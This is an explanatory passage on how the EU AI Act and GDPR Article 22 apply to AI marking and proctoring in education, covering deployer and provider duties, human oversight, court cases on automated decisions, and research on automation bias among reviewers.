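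The institution must describe how, how often and for how long it will use the system, and which groups of people this is likely to affect. It must also set out the specific harms these groups face, how human oversight will work, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It must notify the national market surveillance authority of the results. It can reuse an earlier assessment for a similar case, including one by the provider, but must update anything that has changed.

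For a proctoring tool, the assessment should cover students with tics or disabilities that affect their movements, and students who share a room. It should also include how many flags reviewers expect each day and how many hours they have to review them. If the section on human oversight included only the statement that a member of staff reviews every flag, the authority would learn little from it.

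### A university sets up a chatbot to mark exams

Suppose a university buys licences for a general-purpose chatbot and uses it to mark first-year history exams. Staff write the marking scheme into a standing instruction. Lecturers upload the scripts, and the chatbot proposes marks.

The university is at least a deployer, even though the chatbot runs on another company's computers. Jones Walker reports that the Commission's transparency guidelines define deployers by their responsibility for deciding to use a system and for how it is used, which doesn't necessarily require technical control. It is harder to determine whether the university is also a provider.

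Under Article 25(1), an organisation takes on the provider's duties if it puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk, as datalawgy explains in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a chatbot company is the provider of a high-risk system if it has not consistently excluded marking as a use of its chatbot. The university then remains a deployer unless it rebrands the chatbot as its own or substantially modifies it.

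If the company has excluded marking, the university changes the chatbot's purpose by setting it up to mark exams, and becomes a provider. A university that builds its own marking tool on top of a language model is also a provider, even without Article 25, because it has developed a system and put it into service under its own name. The National Law Review notes that this applies even if an organisation uses the system only internally.

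As a provider, the university would have to produce:

- a risk management file that covers, for example, bias against second-language writers and essays that contain hidden instructions to the chatbot;
- evidence about the data, including tests on past scripts with agreed human marks;
- technical documentation and instructions for lecturers, with the accuracy it measured;
- automatic logs that record the script, the version of the model, the proposed mark and what the lecturer did with it;
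- an interface that supports all five abilities in Article 14, which an ordinary chat window is unlikely to do;
- a quality management system and a plan for monitoring the tool once it is in service;
- a conformity assessment, which education providers carry out themselves, followed by an EU declaration of conformity, CE marking and an entry in the EU database.

It would still owe everything that a deployer owes, including the fundamental rights impact assessment if it is a public university.

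The data requirement is especially hard to meet, since the university did not choose the chatbot's training data and probably cannot see them. Article 25 normally obliges the original provider to cooperate with the new one, but not if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The exclusion that makes the university a provider can therefore also excuse the company from providing the documents the university needs. A university that integrates a general-purpose model into its own tool has a better claim, because Article 53 entitles it to certain information from the model's provider.

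Updates also cause problems. If the company replaces the underlying model in March, the accuracy the university measured in January applies only to the old system. Most universities would do better to buy a tool whose provider accepts these duties, or to use the chatbot only for formative comments on drafts.

### Guidance and the missing standard

The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only classification, and guidance on compliance is to follow, according to Bollard, King and colleagues' *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026). In June, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported that the Commission's AI Office was developing guidelines on two of the questions raised by the chatbot example: how responsibilities are divided between companies along the supply chain, and what counts as a substantial modification.

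Technical standards are supposed to fill in the engineering detail. A harmonised European standard includes an annex that maps its clauses to the Act, and a provider that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, as Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture*. In practice, an authority would have to show why following the standard was not enough. The presumption begins only once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal.

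The standards committee originally planned for a single document, prEN 18229-1, to cover logging, transparency and human oversight, and ISS (2025), Serbia's standards institute, still listed it with that scope. The committee has since split the work. iTeh's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists logging as the only subject of Part 1, and Smith reported in June that this part had reached the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment and vote.

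Human oversight has moved to Part 3, prEN 18229-3. DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took public comments until 7 October. In March, ISS (2026) listed Part 3 as also covering transparency, but the August draft has only human oversight in its title.

The draft's headings suggest that it will be more practical than Article 14. It has clauses on testing for automation bias, on overload, and on reviewing who has been given oversight work. It also sorts oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Rescoring a sample of essays seems to be retrospective review, while a live proctoring queue seems to involve intervention after an alert. Schools cannot rely on the draft yet, because the text may change and a draft gives no presumption of conformity.

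### From legal requirement to evidence

In the meantime, providers and deployers have to work from the Act. The table shows one way to turn each requirement into a feature or working practice, and then into evidence an inspector could ask for. The Act does not prescribe these features.

| Requirement | Design feature or practice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Understand limits, 14(4)(a) | Warnings about weak spots and a view of the whole batch | Error rates by type of answer and group of students |
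| Automation bias, 14(4)(b) | Practice mode with deliberate errors | Each reviewer's practice results |
| Interpret output, 14(4)(c) | Reasons and uncertainty beside each mark, flag or score | Trials in which reviewers explain what an output means |
| Override, 14(4)(d) | Changing an output takes no more effort than approving it | One override traced through to the student's record |
| Stop, 14(4)(e) | A control that halts the system and holds unreleased results | Report of a rehearsal and a list of staff who can use it |
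| Risk management, 9 | Restrictions on uses where serious risks remain | Risk file with dated revisions |
| Data governance, 10 | Training and test data that resemble the actual learners | Description of the data and their known gaps |
| Technical documentation, 11 | A file that the provider updates with each version | The file for the version now in use |
| Logs, 12 and 26 | Automatic record of output, reviewer, time and final decision | A sample of complete logs |
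| Instructions and accuracy, 13 and 15 | Plain instructions with the measured accuracy | The copy that reviewers received, and the test behind the figure |
| Competent reviewers, 26(2) | Named reviewers with protected time and power to change results | Training records, rotas and caseloads |
| Input data, 26(4) | Checks on scans, video and student records | Examples of inputs that staff rejected |
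| Monitoring, 26(5) | A route for reporting faults and suspending use | Fault reports and the action that followed |
| Rights assessment, 27 | Assessment before first use, with a date for review | The assessment and the notification to the authority |
| AI literacy, 4 | Training that fits each person's role | Course materials and attendance |

### Does the Act require oversight that works?

An institution could produce most of that evidence and still have reviewers who catch no errors. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) argues that Article 14 requires a person to be able to override the system, and that a regulator can hardly verify this ability. A regulator can see that the institution appointed and trained someone, but Bauer considers procedure a poor proxy for ability. He runs a compliance firm and proposes contractual liability as a better signal, so he has some interest in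 the problem. Still, the wording of Article 14(4) supports him, since it lists what overseers must be "enabled" to do but doesn't require them to do it.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) likewise describes effective oversight as hard to address through traditional compliance testing. Green, whom Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) quote in *AI and Human Oversight*, goes further, arguing that people cannot perform the oversight that policies require of them, so the policies legitimize faulty algorithms. He argues that institutions should become the main safeguard instead.

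The best reply to Bauer's objection rests on the word "effectively" in Article 14(1), which Laux and Ruschemeier argue makes effectiveness the legal standard. They say the requirement becomes meaningless if a provider never checks whether its measures make reviewers aware of automation bias. On this view, even a prominent warning banner falls short if nobody has tested it.

This reply is persuasive but not conclusive. The full phrase is that people "can" effectively oversee the system, and Bauer could answer that this still describes an ability. Even on his reading, the lecturer's university would fail the requirement, because she had no time to oversee the marks effectively. The two readings lead to different results when a reviewer has the time, skill and authority to check but doesn't. In that case, the reply needs evidence about what reviewers actually do.

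Such evidence is hard to get afterwards. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that it usually takes many decisions to show automation bias, and that re-creating the work as an experiment would probably cost too much. Some decisions also have no correct answer to compare them with. Two experienced markers may disagree over whether an essay deserves 58 or 66, so a lecturer who accepted the system's mark of 58 hasn't necessarily deferred to it.

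They expect courts to rely instead on experts who examine the conditions in which reviewers worked. Testing each oversight arrangement in advance could be the "gold standard", but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies will want to require such costly testing for every high-risk system. They suggest that harmonised standards should at least refer to current research, and the draft's clause on testing for automation bias may partly do this.

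An expert could also look at the time stamps in the logs, which would show how quickly the lecturer approved her marks.

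## When does a decision legally count as a person's own?

A university that releases 200 automated marks without anyone checking them could already be breaking EU data protection law, however the courts eventually interpret "effectively" in the AI Act. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. A lecturer's click on "approve" doesn't necessarily exempt the university, because regulators and courts look at whether she influenced the result.

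Article 22 of the GDPR also has no list of high-risk uses. The European Commission's draft guidelines leave homework plagiarism checkers and most learning analytics outside the AI Act's high-risk category, but Article 22 can still apply to both if they lead to a serious decision about a student without real human involvement.

### What Article 22 prohibits

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out how Article 22 works in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), a dispute over credit scores usually known as SCHUFA, after the company that produced the scores. Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision is "based solely on automated processing", and it has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Although the article uses the word "right", the court treats it as a prohibition, so a university can break it even if no student complains.

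The court reads "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score, so a mark, a place in a lower maths group or a withheld exam result should count too. Marking also involves personal data, which includes both a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments on them, according to *SoK*, a review of methods for grading law exams (Nagl, 2026).

It is less clear which decisions are serious enough. *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), from the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, a European advisory body, gives university admissions as a possible example. Its criteria are whether a decision could significantly affect someone's circumstances or choices, have a lasting impact on them, or exclude or discriminate against them. A failed final exam seems to qualify. A weekly quiz worth 5% of a course probably doesn't, although the Commission's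 draft classifies software that grades such a quiz as high-risk. A risk score that leads only to a phone call wouldn't qualify either, but one that automatically moves a student to an easier course might.

### Exceptions and safeguards

Article 22 permits fully automated decisions in three situations, none of which fits grading very well: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights, or the person has given explicit consent.

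A private university might argue that it needs automated marking to fulfil its contract with students. But the Working Party doesn't consider automated decisions necessary if a less intrusive method would achieve the same goal, and lecturers have long marked essays without automation. The argument is stronger for admissions. The Working Party accepts that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to remove the irrelevant ones, and a popular university could make the same argument. Consent is doubtful if a student who refuses can't sit the exam. For a state exam system, national legislation is probably the most realistic basis.

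Recital 71 of the GDPR, part of the law's explanatory preamble, states that fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects should not concern children. The Working Party doesn't read this as an absolute ban, but it recommends that organisations not normally rely on the exceptions for children unless necessary, for example to protect a child's welfare. Sensitive data is also subject to tighter limits. A college that wanted a fully automated risk model to use students' health records would need their explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

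Even where an exception applies, the student must be able to give her side, contest the decision and get a person to intervene. That reviewer must have the authority and ability to change the decision. The Working Party expects the reviewer to assess all the relevant data thoroughly, including anything the student has added.

Article 22 doesn't apply to a decision if a person was meaningfully involved before it was made. A review afterwards is only a safeguard for an automated decision that the law already allows, so a university can't defend marks that no person checked by pointing out that students may appeal.

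### What counts as human involvement

The Working Party says that organisations can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies a system's profiles to people without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. When the organisation assesses the risks to people's data, it should record how much humans are involved in the decision and at what stage.

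This partly answers Bauer's objection that Article 14 of the AI Act only requires people to be able to override a system. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, being able to override the system isn't enough if the reviewer never considers doing so.

A lecturer can have "influence" over a mark without changing it, because she may read the essay carefully and agree with the tool. But her own assessment must have been able to lead to a different mark, which is harder to establish than the number of marks she changed.

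### SCHUFA and scores that decide

SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court called OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose all the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

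The CJEU rejected this division of labour. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU held that producing the score was itself a decision under Article 22 because the score played a "determining role". It was worried that treating the score as only preparation would leave a gap in people's protection. SCHUFA would not owe the applicant an explanation of an automated decision, and the bank generally couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

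The closest parallel in education is a testing company that sends scores to universities, which reject almost every applicant below a cutoff. The company's score could count as the decision, even though an admissions officer signs each rejection letter. But a university that runs its own grading tool controls both the tool and the lecturer, so it can't blame another organisation for the missing explanation. Even so, Nagl relies on the judgment to warn that an examiner who adopts a model's grade unchanged risks making a solely automated decision.

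It is unclear how far that warning extends. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the court's conclusion that the score was a decision depended on a factual finding about how lenders behaved. Banks might refuse nearly everyone with a low score because nobody considers the applications, or because someone reviews each one and agrees with the score. The court didn't need to distinguish these cases, but in grading they are very different. If a tool is usually right, a careful lecturer will usually agree with it. A high rate of agreement is a reason to investigate how she works, but it would be unfair to treat it as proof that she does nothing.

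### Uber's two reviewers

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether Uber's review process was real. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, software first looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two employees on a risk team then made the final decision. Uber's internal protocols required them to analyse other facts as well as the software's information.

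The court found that three of the four decisions were solely automated, even though Uber's review process sounds better than many university marking policies. Uber hadn't explained how its employees had influenced these decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court thought Uber had not shown that the reviews were much more than a "purely symbolic act". The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which made human involvement plausible enough.

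De Clercq reports that a lower court had earlier accepted Uber's description of the process, including the rule that both employees had to agree. The appeal court reached the opposite conclusion about much the same procedure. It wanted to know what the reviewers had contributed in each driver's case, and a written protocol couldn't show that. For the same reason, a university policy requiring two staff members to confirm every AI mark would be weak evidence.

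The interview is an imperfect test because it shows that a person became involved, but the interviewer may already have decided to follow the software. For suspected cheating, a hearing before any penalty would be a similar sign. Lecturers don't normally interview students before marking their essays, so a university would need other evidence, such as the lecturer's own comments on the script or a record of her own provisional mark.

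In October 2023 the court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply with the ruling, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger penalty, fining Uber €824.99 million, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, its French counterpart. The Dutch authority found that Uber had suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed others for low ratings, all without human intervention. Uber told Reuters, in a report carried by Euronext, that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent removals. Uber will appeal, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

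Because the authority found no human involvement, the fine shows little about how much review is enough. It is more useful as a guide to temporary measures. If a proctoring system automatically withholds a result on suspicion of cheating, the university can't assume that a later panel review makes Article 22 irrelevant, because the student may lose a place on her next course in the meantime.

### Three lecturers with the same tool

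Suppose Ruth, Imran and Helen each have 200 final-year essays to mark, and the same AI tool proposes a mark for each essay. The marks count towards students' degrees, and none of the exceptions in Article 22 applies.

Ruth approves all 200 marks without opening an essay. She has expertise in the subject and full authority to change any mark, but she uses neither, so these decisions are solely automated and her university is breaking Article 22.

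Helen marks each essay before she sees the tool's mark, then compares the two and rereads the essay if they are more than five marks apart. The decisions are hers, even if the tool agrees with every one. But if she switched to the tool's mark whenever the two differed, her reading would have no more effect than Ruth's clicking. Her university should therefore keep her first marks as well as the final ones.

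Imran's case is the hardest to judge. He spends 90 seconds on each essay and checks that the proposed mark looks about right. This takes him five hours, and he changes six marks.

In his favour, he has the necessary expertise and authority, he opened every essay, and his six changes show he was willing to disagree. But at 250 words a minute he can read only about 375 words of a 1,500-word essay, so he can hardly have considered all the relevant data. His six changes may also not count as human involvement in the other 194 students' grades, because Article 22 concerns decisions about individuals. Uber's interview with one driver did not count as human involvement in its decisions about the other three.

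According to Nagl, what counts as substantive review is unsettled. A court might accept skimming if Imran's university could show that skimming reliably catches bad marks. Without that evidence, the university would be taking a considerable risk with marks that decide degrees.

German examination law is stricter than Article 22. Nagl explains that examiners must personally read each script and evaluate it independently, which neither Ruth nor Imran has done. However, federal constitutional law doesn't forbid a second examiner from seeing the first examiner's grade. By analogy, a lecturer who sees the tool's mark but reads every essay in full might comply, although that mark comes from a machine rather than a colleague.

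### Academic judgement in England

Students at English universities can take unresolved complaints to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). Under the Higher Education Act 2004, the OIA can't consider a complaint to the extent that it concerns academic judgement. It can't decide, for example, that an essay deserved 66 instead of 58, and the courts are similarly unwilling to do so.

In Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), Jim Dickinson argues that universities could lose their protection from student challenges to academic judgement if AI does their marking. The OIA defines academic judgement as concerning matters "where the opinion of an academic expert is essential", so a judgement doesn't qualify merely because an academic made it. The OIA's draft new rules go further and describe a decision that only someone with the appropriate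 expertise can make. On Dickinson's reading, although a student can't dispute an expert's view of her essay, the OIA can investigate whether any expert formed one, because that is a question of fact.

Ruth's university would have no good answer to such a complaint, but Helen's could point to her original marks. The OIA would have to examine what Imran did in his 90 seconds, much as the Amsterdam court examined what Uber's risk team had contributed.

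The OIA has published one related case, which Dickinson describes. An MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on their dissertation, and the university denied it. The OIA found it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account of how they had marked the work than to an AI-detection tool. The case doesn't settle what would happen if a university admitted that AI had proposed the mark, so Dickinson's argument is still a prediction.

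He also thinks universities face an awkward choice. According to a working paper he cites from Ofqual, England's exam regulator, there is no efficiency gain if a person properly reviews every response. But if the tool saves time only because the academic skips some of the thinking, the mark is no longer fully her judgement. This is a strong argument against using AI for the first mark, but it doesn't apply to every use. A lecturer could mark an essay herself and save time by having the tool draft the feedback or act as a second marker.

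A university might reply that its academics exercised their judgement earlier, when they wrote the marking scheme and tested the tool. This reply is convincing for a multiple-choice test, where the expertise goes into the questions and the answer key, but less so for an essay, because experts disagree about how well an argument meets the scheme.

Without the protection, the OIA could examine how the university arrived at the mark. The university would then have to defend its process, which is harder than saying that the mark is a matter of academic judgement. The mark would not automatically rise, because an academic who then read the essay properly might still give it 58. US courts also defer to the academic judgement of teaching staff, and Nagl concludes that a professor's evaluation must remain substantive when a model assists.

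### What a student can ask for

Students in the EU have several rights, each with different limits. The two under the AI Act apply only if the system is high-risk, and Nagl lists them among the duties that start on 2 December 2027. The GDPR rights already apply.

| What the student can ask for | Where it comes from | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| To be told that a high-risk system is used on her | AI Act, Article 26 | Doesn't cover systems outside the high-risk category |
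| An explanation of the system's role in a decision | AI Act, Article 86 | Doesn't cover systems outside the high-risk category |
| To be told about a solely automated decision and its logic | GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Real human involvement can remove the specific duty |
| Her data and any profile built from them | GDPR, Article 15 | The institution can protect some trade secrets |
| Correction of inaccurate data or an inaccurate profile | GDPR, Article 16 | A prediction isn't inaccurate just because it doesn't come true |
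| An end to profiling because of her particular situation | GDPR, Article 21 | Applies only to some legal bases, and compelling grounds can override it |
| Human intervention and a chance to contest the result | GDPR, Article 22 | Applies to automated decisions that the law permits |

The right to correction helps a student when a risk model has her attendance record wrong, but it helps less when the record is right and the prediction seems unfair. The Working Party gives the example of a patient whom a computer places in a group at high risk of heart disease. The profile may be statistically correct even if he never becomes ill, but he can add a statement with further information. A student could likewise add that she missed three weeks of classes because she was in hospital.

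The right to object may be more powerful. It applies when an institution relies on its public task or its legitimate interests to process the data, as a state university often will. When a student objects, the institution must stop profiling her unless it can show compelling grounds that override her interests, and the burden of proof is on the institution.

#### Getting an explanation

A student who wants to contest a mark first needs to know how the university arrived at it. Under the GDPR, she can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the Uber case and two related ones, the Amsterdam court expected this information to include the factors the system used and their relative weight. The explanation had to be full enough for the drivers to understand the reasons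 for the decision, and the companies couldn't cite trade secrecy to withhold it entirely.

Nagl describes the student's entitlement as an explanation of the procedure and principles applied. For an essay, this might include the criteria, how much each one counted and where the student lost marks. The university wouldn't have to hand over the whole algorithm, which would be of little use to her.

However, the Amsterdam court limited this right to solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises the limit because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person formally decides, and he thinks the wording of the GDPR allows a broader reading. The Austrian data protection authority had adopted a broader reading in 2020, when it granted a request about a decision that was not fully automated.

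On the narrower reading, Ruth's students can demand an explanation but Helen's can't. Imran's students can't tell whether they have that right, because it depends on whether his review was real, which they can't judge without knowing how he marked.

Metikoš also pointed out in 2023 that the proposed AI Act gave the people affected no right to an explanation. The final Act includes this right in Article 86, which lets a candidate ask what part the system played in the decision. This should help students whose lecturer reviewed a mark the system proposed.

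#### Review and appeal

The GDPR's right to human intervention is similarly limited to automated decisions that an exception allows. If a university shows that its lecturer really did decide a mark, Article 22 doesn't entitle the student to a second reviewer. She has to rely on national law or the university's own appeal rules.

Those rules can be demanding. In Germany, according to Nagl, if a candidate raises substantiated objections, the original examiners must reconsider the mark themselves. No other body can do this for them, and written reasons are not a substitute. The rule is based on the assumption that they assessed the script in the first place. If Ruth worked in Germany, nobody would have read the essay before she was asked to reconsider its mark.

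An appeal is also of little value if the reviewer looks only at the tool's mark and the first lecturer's approval, then approves the mark too. The student should be able to say what she thinks went wrong, and the reviewer should go back to the essay, the recording or the attendance record. For a proctoring flag, the reviewer should also consider her explanation of why she looked away from the screen.

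### Errors that appeals miss

Appeals work best when a student can see that something is wrong with her own result. They are much worse at finding small errors that affect a whole group.

Suppose that an AI tool marks 2,000 essays on a 100-point scale and gives three marks too few to each of the 300 students who write in a second language. A student who gets 61 cannot know that she should have got 64. If 5% of the group appeal, the university reviews 15 essays. Even if it corrects all 15, the other 285 students keep the wrong mark, and the tool may make the same error next year.

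The university probably wouldn't correct all 15 either, because human markers disagree too. Nagl cites a study in which 15 or 16 people marked each of 15 scripts from a German law exam for beginners. On average, the highest and lowest marks for the same script were 6.47 points apart on an 18-point scale. A reviewer who gives an essay three marks more than the tool did would therefore reasonably put the difference down to ordinary disagreement.

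The error can be shown only by comparing many essays. Suppose lecturers re-mark 100 of the affected essays and 100 others without seeing the tool's marks, and the difference between lecturer and tool has a standard deviation of five marks. The average difference in each group then has a standard error of about half a mark (five divided by the square root of 100), so a three-mark gap between the two averages would be hard to dismiss as chance.

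The students who appeal aren't a random sample. Someone who has just missed a grade boundary has more reason to appeal than someone in the middle of the range, and some students have more time, confidence or help from their families. Hardly anyone appeals against a mark that is too high, but if places on the next course are limited, a tool that is too generous to one group harms the other applicants.

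A collective complaint can deal with some of this. The Uber fine began with a complaint to the CNIL in 2020 from the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association that represented more than 170 drivers. Together, the drivers' cases revealed a practice that one driver might have taken for an isolated mistake. But the fine came six years later, and most students would have graduated by then.

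The Working Party recommends that organisations frequently check their data for bias, regularly review the accuracy of automated decisions, and use what they find to improve the system. A university can do this once it has all 2,000 marks and before it releases any to students.

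## When do human reviewers catch a system's errors?

Experiments mostly suggest that people are not good at noticing when a machine is wrong, which makes Imran's 90-second checks harder to defend. The results depend heavily on the reviewer and the task. People and AI together do better on average than either alone when the people are better at the task than the AI. If the people are worse at it, their changes tend to make the results worse. Seeing the machine's answer first can also lead people into mistakes they would rarely make on their own.

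### A thousand proposed marks

Suppose an AI tool proposes 1,000 marks, of which 80 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 40% of the wrong marks, which is 32, and wrongly changes 3% of the 920 right ones, which is about 28. She has changed about 60 marks, so she is clearly not approving everything automatically. But 48 of the tool's errors remain and she has added about 28 of her own, so about 76 students get a wrong mark, about four fewer than without her review.

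Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish signals from noise, describes a reviewer with two quantities. Her sensitivity is how well she tells right outputs from wrong ones, and her threshold is how wrong a mark has to look before she overrides it. Two reviewers with the same sensitivity can behave very differently if one changes anything that looks odd and the other changes only glaring mistakes.

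The usual measure of sensitivity is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of wrong marks changed) − z(share of right marks changed)

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For this reviewer, d′ is −0.25 − (−1.88), or about 1.6. A d′ of zero would mean she changed the same share of right marks as wrong ones.

The table compares different reviewers on the same 1,000 marks. It assumes that each reviewer's impressions of right marks and of wrong marks follow two bell curves of equal width. "Better sensitivity" means a d′ of about 2.4.

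| Reviewer | Wrong marks corrected | Right marks spoiled | Marks changed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original reviewer | 32 | 28 | 60 | 76 |
| Same sensitivity, readier to override | 48 | 78 | 126 | 110 |
| Same sensitivity, more reluctant | 20 | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| Better sensitivity, spoils as many right marks | 56 | 28 | 84 | 52 |
| Better sensitivity, more reluctant | 46 | 12 | 58 | 46 |

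Telling the reviewer to override more often, so that she misses fewer than 48 errors, makes the results worse here. She corrects 16 more wrong marks but spoils 50 more right ones. That is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than three times as much harm as a spoiled mark, which is possible if the tool's errors are off by 20 marks and hers by three. Making her more reluctant to override helps slightly, but then she misses 60 of the tool's errors. A large improvement requires better sensitivity, so she needs the time, knowledge and information to tell a wrong mark from a right one.

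The reviewer in the last row changes 58 marks, almost as many as the original reviewer, but leaves 30 fewer errors. Both reviewers have an override rate, the share of outputs that a reviewer changes, of about 6%, so you can't tell from it which of them is doing the job well.

The effect of review also depends on the tool's accuracy. If only 40 of the 1,000 marks had been wrong, the original reviewer would have corrected 16 and changed about 29 correct marks to wrong ones, leaving about 53 errors instead of 40. At these rates, she breaks even when about 7% of the proposed marks are wrong, so if a university buys a more accurate tool, its reviewers may start to introduce more errors than they correct.

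### Why capable reviewers miss errors

Automation bias can affect people who know how to do the task. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people used the colours of cells to judge whether an invented tissue sample showed a disease. In the third, with 243 participants, the AI gave the wrong answer on one mix of colours, which made up a sixth of the samples. People who worked alone got 4% of those samples wrong. People who saw the AI's recommendation got 35% wrong, or 32% if they had read a warning that AI can make mistakes.

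More than 80% of the people with AI help said they had noticed errors in its recommendations. On average, they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the actual 17%. Yet they still followed it on samples they could have judged correctly. Likewise, a lecturer may truthfully say that she knows the tool makes mistakes and still approve them.

Anchoring occurs when a number someone has already seen pulls their own estimate toward it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, measures it by asking people for one estimate without the AI and another with it. The score is the distance a person moved from their first estimate, divided by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the AI's figure. Suppose a lecturer gives an essay 66, sees the tool's proposed mark of 58, and settles on 60. She has moved six marks and is still two away from the tool's mark, so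 her score is 6 ÷ (6 + 2), or 0.75. She would score 0 if she kept her own mark and 1 if she adopted the tool's.

Moving towards the tool's mark isn't always a mistake, because the tool may have detected something the lecturer missed. The pathology study therefore counts a case as automation bias only if the person's first estimate was right, the AI was wrong, and the person's final answer was wrong too. Nobody can calculate this for a lecturer who sees the 58 before she reads the essay, because she never recorded a 66.

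Rare errors are also hard to catch, because checking seldom finds anything. If a tool gets one mark in 200 wrong, a lecturer who reads 200 essays in full will find at most one error on average, and her attention will very likely drift. She also has good reason to override fewer marks, because when nearly all the marks are right, one that looks odd is more likely to be right too. An observer would find it hard to tell this sensible caution from boredom. The AI in Vicente and Matute's experiment was wrong on a sixth of the samples, so their results can't show how people would behave with a tool that is almost always right.

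Time pressure mainly reduces sensitivity. In 90 seconds, Imran may have time to notice that an essay answers the wrong question, but not that its argument fails on the fourth page. The tool's assessment is the only complete one he has, so he has little choice but to rely on it. *Stuck on Suggestions* compares people's estimates with and without a time limit, and a university could run the same comparison with its reviewers before deciding how many scripts to give each one.

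Overriding a score can be riskier for the reviewer than accepting it. A reviewer who accepts a 58 that should have been 66 makes the same mistake as the tool, but one who changes a correct 58 to 66 makes a mistake of their own and may have to explain it. In the opinion piece *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) claims that systems penalise exactly the person who overrides them, but this is not a research finding.

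Agreeing with the system also carries a risk for the lecturer. If a student later proves that her mark was wrong, the log records which lecturer approved it. The university can then blame that lecturer, even though it allowed only 18 seconds per essay and the lecturer had responsibility for the marks without any practical control over them.

### Greek teachers and a wrong mark

The most direct evidence about marking comes from Greece. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, showed each of 1,339 teachers one piece of student work with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 and a checklist showing which of the five answers were correct. The proposed mark was too harsh for some teachers' piece of work, which had four correct answers and deserved 8, and too lenient for the others', which had one and deserved 2. The experiment also randomly varied whether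 teachers read that a colleague or an AI system had proposed the mark. Each teacher then gave the work a mark of their own.

When the proposed mark was harsh, teachers' final marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had proposed it, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated the gap at 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposed mark was lenient, the averages were 1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for an AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

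The AI label seems to have made teachers less willing to correct a harsh mark. It probably didn't affect how well they could see the error, because all the teachers had the same information from the checklist.

The label made less difference than the headline result suggests, and the averages are more worrying. The proposed mark was three points out, and the checklist made the right mark almost obvious. Yet teachers removed only about half of the error when the proposed mark was harsh and little more than a third when it was lenient, whoever they thought had proposed it. Some may have had reasons, since several commented that they take illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances into account, and some may dislike giving anyone 2 out of 10. The experiment had no group that marked the work without seeing the proposed 5, so it can't show how much of the remaining error came from anchoring.

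It is also unclear why the label mattered. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let harsh marks stand when they thought the AI was competent and, to a lesser extent, responsible for its decisions. But the researchers asked about these perceptions only after the teachers had marked the work. They also report that teachers rated human graders as more able than AI in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the AI label made a harsh grader seem more competent.

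Monash University's *AI blind spot* highlights the finding that younger, more highly educated and technologically confident teachers were the most likely to defer to a harsh AI mark. The paper presents this finding more cautiously because the uncertainty ranges for some of these groups overlap. This evidence doesn't justify choosing reviewers by age, but it also gives schools no reason to assume that teachers who are enthusiastic about new software will be the best at checking it.

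Real marking is harder than this task. Lecturers don't get a checklist of what is right in an essay, and they mark hundreds of scripts rather than one. Goulas and colleagues think ambiguity, fatigue and time pressure could make people either rely more on the AI or judge more independently. Two registered trials are designed to fill some of the gaps. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* examines how context and explanations affect teachers' use of AI marks, and *Teacher Biases and AI* examines whether access to AI narrows or widens differences in marks based on a student's name.

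### Discriminatory recommendations

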